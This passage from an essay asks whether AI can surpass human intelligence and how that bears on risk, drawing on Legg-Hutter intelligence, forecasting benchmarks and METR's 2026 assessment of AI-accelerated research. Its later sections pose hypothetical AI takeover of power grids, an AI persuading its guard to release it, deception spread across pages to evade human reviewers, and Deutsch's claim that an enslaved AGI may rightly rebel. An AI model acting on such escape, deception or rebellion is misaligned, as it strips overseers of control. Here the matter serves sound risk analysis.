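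Carlsmith also points to differences in ability among people and among species. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and broadly similar in design, yet chimpanzees don't do physics. The first species to build telescopes is unlikely to also have the best possible mind. Human brains had to be small enough for mothers to give birth to and use no more energy than foragers could supply. Evolution also works in small steps, and Yudkowsky notes that it never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, although engineers routinely use steel and wheels.

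Even if Deutsch is right that there is no threshold above the one humans have passed, two minds past that threshold could differ as much as a beginner and a Nobel laureate, or far more. These arguments don't establish how to build a better mind, or whether present methods lead to one.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

To say that a machine has more general ability than a person, we need some way of comparing performance across very different tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

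Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person. Given everything that has happened so far, it chooses an action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a job.
- E is the set of all environments that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
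- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons always pays. In the second, a press pays only if it differs from the one before. The third is a game of chess. Let their shortest descriptions be 3, 4 and 10 bits long. (Real ones would be much longer.) Their weights are then 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1,024. With some invented rewards, the scores come out like this:

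| Agent | Left button | Alternating | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess computer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1438 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1877 |
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1885 |

The simple learner only records which button has given the best rewards, but it scores nearly 150 times as high as the chess computer. Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

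The example makes the person look almost perfect only because it has so few environments. Each complicated environment has a tiny weight, but there are so many that their combined weight matters.

Hutter had earlier described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI treats each environment in E as a hypothesis about which one it is in, and starts by giving each a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, these are 66% for the left button, 33% for alternating and 0.5% for chess. AIXI updates the probabilities after each observation and always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. If there is no chessboard in sight and pressing left twice is rewarded both times, the probability of the first environment rises to 100%, because under the alternating rule the second press would have brought no reward.

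Anyone could do this by hand for three environments, but no computer can do it for all of them, because no program can work out K for every environment.

The maximum has to be out of reach for any program. For any program that always responds the same way to the same history, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of it, predicts its next action, and rewards only other actions. The program would earn nothing there, though an agent that acted at random would earn something. This method fails against AIXI only because no program can run a copy of AIXI. If a program could simulate a brain, people too would fail in some environments where other agents succeed.

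So the measure gives a clear meaning to "more general than people", and puts the top of the scale above any person or computer. It doesn't show how close to the top a real machine could get. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each further gain. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score well, because much of the brain is specialised for our own eyes and ears, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already do better. One could also object that we live in only one world, so an average over every conceivable world isn't what we care about.

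### Kelly and Chollet on many-sided intelligence

Kelly thinks that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. No one can put a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in order of intelligence. Kelly thinks AI systems will differ from us and be better at some things, but that a mind that does everything won't do each thing as well as a specialist, because engineers always face trade-offs.

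Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions but doesn't think this stops one mind from being more capable than another. Houses also have many good and bad features, and a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack. If one mind were better than another at planning, learning, remembering and communicating, we could tell it was more capable without a single scale. Improving one ability can mean giving up some of another when resources are fixed, but a machine could have far more resources than a brain. With a thousand times the memory and power, it might be worse at each task than a machine of the same size built for that task, and still be better than us at all of them.

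Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Kelly's claim that human intelligence evolved for survival and occupies one corner of a vast space of possible minds. If that claim is right, it would be surprising to find the maximum of any ability in our corner, except perhaps understanding other people. The physical constraints on neurons are also evidence that we aren't the limit, though Kelly says there is no such evidence.

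Kelly's argument about experiments is stronger. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If a cure takes ten years to find and nine of those go to experiments, instant thinking would save one year. A better thinker might save more by choosing better experiments, but couldn't skip them all.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published a similar essay that year, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that every intelligence is specialised for its situation, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist.

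A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose someone flips a coin three times, and all eight sequences of heads and tails are equally likely. Any rule for predicting the third flip from the first two will be right for exactly four sequences, so a clever rule does no better than a stupid one, because there is no pattern to find.

Our world has patterns. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, it will probably do so again, and a theorem that gives equal weight to worlds where it won't tells us little about this one. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. A rule by the mathematician Laplace gives heads a chance of

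(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, rises to 5/6 after four heads, and gets close to the right answer for any fixed bias within a few hundred flips. A person can do something that Laplace's rule can't. Faced with heads, tails, tails, repeated over and over, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time, while the person soon predicts each flip almost perfectly. Each of these predictors copes with a wider range of worlds than the one before, and nothing suggests that the list ends with us.

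Yudkowsky expects that people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Chollet was right that a mind depends on its surroundings. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities, and an AI without data or tools wouldn't achieve much either. So AI will probably need a rich environment, but companies are already providing one.

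Chollet himself wrote in 2019, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that there is no reason in principle to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound. Yampolskiy agrees with Chollet's earlier essay that people are specialised, and concludes that an AI could be more general than we are. For example, people do worse than a very simple rule when asked to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. AI can estimate someone's age and whether they smoke from a photograph of the retina, which no doctor had known how to do.

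Yampolskiy's most vivid example comes from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and LeCun argues that if a surgeon scrambled them at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as ours do. He is probably right about the visual cortex. But a patient scientist could unscramble the signals on paper by comparing pairs of fibres, because neighbouring points in an image tend to be light or dark together. Comparing all 500 billion pairs at one a second would take about 16,000 years. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of a limit on what people could ever do, but it is a very good example of something a machine could do that no person could finish in a lifetime.

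### Forecasting and the limits of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far surpass people. They argue that technology already extends human ability far beyond what biology alone would allow, so AI should be compared with people who have good tools, including AI. They consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation, which most real work doesn't. They also think that trained people are already close to the best possible performance in some important tasks, because the remaining error comes from chance. Their examples are persuading people to act against their own interests and forecasting events such as elections. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially people working in teams.

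Forecasters often measure error by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a chance p of happening and a forecaster says q. The expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of two parts, one from the event's randomness and one from the forecaster's error. Lower scores are better, and only the second part depends on skill. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster 0.21. The first forecaster has almost nothing left to gain, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

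But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Among many events like this one, better evidence might show that three-quarters have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.09, less than half the apparent minimum. So error that everyone attributes to chance may be removable, even if no one yet knows how.

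Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a forecaster's hit rate means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were, so the only fair test is to compare forecasters with one another. The Metaculus Cup does this in a contest open to people and programs. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots based on ordinary commercial models came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. In September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and another came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

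Winning a contest with so many entrants takes some luck, so a comparison with professionals is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Astral Codex Ten had described AI as far behind the professionals as of May. The accounts may differ partly because combining ten bots cancels out some of their individual mistakes.

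In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a separate test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the test gives forecasters the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined these questions and found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. A program that copied the price would have done very well. So on these questions, AI and the superforecasters may look equal because neither can improve on the market price.

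Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction stands for now, since the bots have only tied with a team of professionals. We would expect two seasons of ties if both sides were near the limit of forecasting, but we might also see them if AI were on its way past the professionals. That is quite possible, given that a 20-point gap closed in about a year. If the bots are still only level in 2028, I think we should take the idea of a limit in forecasting much more seriously. Even then, it wouldn't carry over to fields such as mathematics, where AI has recently done what no person had managed.

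### How broad is AI in late 2026?

Kelly predicted in 2017 that no single entity would surpass us at everything we do. At the time, even the most general game-playing method needed a separately trained copy for each game. A single large language model can now write a program, translate a poem and explain a tax form without being retrained for each task.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), the hardest recent test in physics, consists of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. The problems were unpublished, so the model can't have remembered the answers. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

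Genewein and colleagues mention that an OpenAI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs by itself. But a model that completes some very long jobs may still fail at some short ones, as Redwood Research's predictions implied.

Researchers call this pattern jagged ability. A person who can do advanced physics will nearly always say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday, but some leading models can't be relied on to do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5,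 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40 and declines the rest, so about 72% of the answers it gives are right. The other gives wrong answers to only 4% of them, so about 97% of its answers are right. Both get the same number right, but only the second is much use to someone who can't check the answers. The low figures for Google's models suggest that engineers can largely fix this tendency to guess, and that it isn't inherent to language models.

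Other weaknesses may be harder to fix. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning from experience, working with very long documents and robust planning, and they expect progress to stay uneven. There may also be weaknesses that no one has noticed, as there were in KataGo. A test of 50 physics problems could miss them, because it measures average performance and no one is searching for questions that make the model fail.

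AI may also be able to do every task in a job without being able to do the job. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan observes that no one has identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may not be "mere bundles of tasks".

Even so, the step from narrow to general ability is much smaller than it was when AlphaGo was the main evidence. The same kind of system, not designed for any one field, now works at or above expert level in physics, mathematics, programming and forecasting, so it is hard to argue that machines can surpass us only in closed worlds like Go. Feedback still matters, and AI is furthest ahead where someone can state a problem exactly and check the answer soon afterwards. In forecasting, where the answer comes months later and depends heavily on chance, the best AI has only matched the best people.

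## Does the answer change the risk from AI?

An AI that was no better than the best people at any problem could still be dangerous if it worked much faster. Suppose an AI can solve exactly the same problems as people, but does a century of their work in a year. If it spends that year finding a way to take over the world's power grids, and securing them takes the same amount of work, people will have done 1% of that work when the AI finishes. Even with a fifty-year head start, they would finish 49 years after the AI.

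People would do worse in a long conflict than in a single race. If the AI makes one new move a year and people need a century to work out each answer, they answer the tenth move nearly a thousand years after the AI made it. They eventually answer every move, consistent with the no-ceiling argument, but the number of unanswered moves keeps growing.

Having the same intellectual reach as an AI therefore gives people little protection if the AI is a faster opponent. Anyone who finds equal reach reassuring has to explain why people wouldn't be so far behind, or why the AI wouldn't be an opponent. David Deutsch has tried to explain both.

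### AGIs as people

In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, from the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch calls it a fallacy to think that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on better and better hardware. He expects the same technology to speed up human thought, but in our example people would have only a year to adopt it. They would probably get extra speed sooner from other AI systems. Their safety would then depend on whether those systems were loyal, far more than on human reach.

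Deutsch also argues that an AGI need not be an opponent. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinking beings create knowledge in the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses. A being that can do this can also question its own goals. A chess program can only try to win, whereas an AGI might decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch concludes that an AGI would be a person, and that creating one would be more like raising a child than writing a program.

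He accepts that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and would deal with the danger in the same way. He thinks AGIs should have full human rights and belong to an open society, where people can criticise ideas and correct mistakes. In his view, an enslaved AGI would be entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some would. He also thinks that forcing a mind to pursue a single goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones fits that idea, but a system that handles surprises badly could still do great harm before it encountered one.

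Daniel Dennett argued that no one could punish a robot that can copy itself. Deutsch replies that a copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share or pay for, so courts could fine a criminal AGI much as they fine people. Fines would work best while computing is expensive. If costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues expect, the same computation will cost about a millionth as much in ten years. An AGI with very little money left after a fine could then run many copies.

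Deutsch's argument also may not cover the AI that companies are building. He wrote that programs had no idea what they were doing, and that anyone who wanted to create an AGI would have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. Companies have kept training models that way, and the models now do original mathematics. If these models don't think in Deutsch's sense, then a system can do advanced research without being the kind of person who might listen to reason. If they do think, that isn't reassuring either, because companies have trained them with a stream of external rewards, which Deutsch calls poison for such a mind.

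### Would a better mind have better values?

Some people who share Deutsch's view argue that moral progress, like scientific progress, comes from better explanations. They think ideas such as equality and liberty spread because they were better than the ideas they replaced. They conclude that a mind that understood the world better than we do should also understand better why murder is wrong, and should see that killing people would destroy a source of new ideas and criticism. They think an AI that is brilliant at physics but can't grasp ethics is a contradiction.

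Critics answer with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A con artist may know how much a victim will suffer and use that knowledge to choose the victim. The AI in the critics' scenario would likewise understand ethics well without having ethical goals.

Deutsch's account of prehistory also makes the hopeful argument harder to accept. He believes our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, in cultures that crushed new ideas and taught people monstrous ones. He thinks we have known better since the Enlightenment. But if he is right about the past, minds with unlimited reach can keep terrible values for thousands of generations. Even if an AI would become kind after a century of reflection, it could do irreversible harm in its first year.

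The same optimists argue that no one can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. One critic pointed to the success of superforecasters, and the reply was that none of them had ever predicted what a new scientific theory would say. That is a fair answer, but the critic's better objection is that if we can't know what future minds will think, we can't be confident that they will be harmless.

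Critics also reject the claim that no one can program creativity until philosophers understand it. Engineers built systems that use language and prove conjectures without first learning how people do either.

To defend their conclusion, the optimists have to show that a mind that understands a moral reason will act on that reason before causing a disaster. Their critics have to show that the ways companies train AI are likely to produce harmful goals, because the orthogonality thesis implies only that a very capable AI could have them.

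### What faster thinking can't speed up

Some work takes time no matter how intelligent the worker is. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however quickly someone designs it, and a factory has to be built before it can make anything. Genewein and colleagues say that even an AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent, and that no one can be certain it would cure ageing or build nanobots that reshape matter at will.

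If a share f of a project can't be accelerated and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments, so that f is a fifth.

| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years |
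| 10 times faster | 9.6 months | 2 years | 3.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1 month | 2 years | 4.8 times faster |
| Infinitely fast | None | 2 years | 5 times faster |

An AI could do a century of work in a year only if at most 1% of that work had to happen in real time. If a fifth of it did, the AI would need at least twenty years. People working at their old pace would still finish eighty years after it, but they would have twenty years to notice what it was doing and stop it.

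How much this helps depends on the project. An AI would need mines and factories to build an army of robots, but it could do nearly all the work of breaking into computers in software. Defenders may then do most of the waiting, since an AI might find a flaw in minutes and the owners of a million machines might take months to install the repair. An AI could also reduce its own waiting by running experiments at the same time.

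### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on how these limits work in practice comes from AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from internal records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

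The main published measure is an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the METR team settled on a factor of 2, but said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

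METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

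Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the removed evidence is stronger than the published figures, though outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

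Anthropic had also been giving outsiders a more reassuring picture than it gave in private. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but in a private version of the same report it called a higher factor plausible. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, whether the company observes the doubling or expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's findings.

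In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. If we take it at face value, the formula above shows one way staff could be 12 times faster while models improve only twice as fast. About 45% of the research would have to be things AI hasn't accelerated, such as waiting for experiments to run. Even infinitely fast help with the rest would then make progress only 2.2 times as fast as before, so little further acceleration would be possible.

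Cotra uses a different model, in which more labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing for experiments. The rate at which researchers find better algorithms depends equally on labour and computing, so if computing stays fixed, the rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers use up the easy ideas first, doubling progress today may take about ten times as much labour. The gains have no ceiling in this model, and a hundred times as much labour would produce better algorithms ten times as fast.

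Both models roughly fit the published numbers, but one implies that the acceleration is almost finished and the other that it has barely begun. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which favours Cotra's model, but Anthropic removed the details. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, though a shortage could still slow it later.

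The amount of code that Anthropic produces doesn't settle the matter either. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that research needn't have grown as much, because coding is only part of the job, but calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. A commenter on Kwa's note suggested that people may be trying out more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

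A doubling is much smaller than the hundredfold advantage in our example. The worry is that faster research could produce AI that speeds up research even more. If one generation of AI took a year to develop and each later generation took half as long as the last, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues expect real growth to slow down long before that point, as it does in other finite systems, but no one knows when.

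### Which dangers need a better kind of mind?

Some scenarios for catastrophe seem to depend on superhuman quality of thought. In one, an AI on an isolated computer has a single conversation to persuade its guard to release it. In another, an AI builds a weapon using physics that no human could understand. If people can understand anything, no AI could have a weapon or plan that we couldn't in principle understand. But speed could produce some of the same effects. An AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as its guard would have the equivalent of almost 17 hours to prepare its reply for every minute the guard spent talking.

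Many other dangers require only a large number of fast systems at about the human level. Governments seeking absolute power have always needed obedient soldiers and officials, and obedient AI could replace many of them. Criminals could attack every hospital in a country at once if each attack no longer needed a skilled person. A terrorist who wanted to make a biological weapon would need an adviser with only an ordinary expert's knowledge, though the laboratory work would still take time. People could also lose control gradually, without any attack, if AI did most of the work and made most of the decisions.

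Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power grows tenfold each year. At that rate, in ten years companies could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people alive.

Supervising even a small fraction of them would be hard. A million copies that each wrote a page an hour would produce 24 million pages a day. Someone who read a page every two minutes for eight hours would get through 240, so reading everything once would take 100,000 people. Even if each page were easy to understand, the readers could miss a plan to deceive them if its parts were spread over thousands of pages.

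Systems like these could also do AI research. If a better kind of mind is possible, a million human-level systems working day and night might build it.
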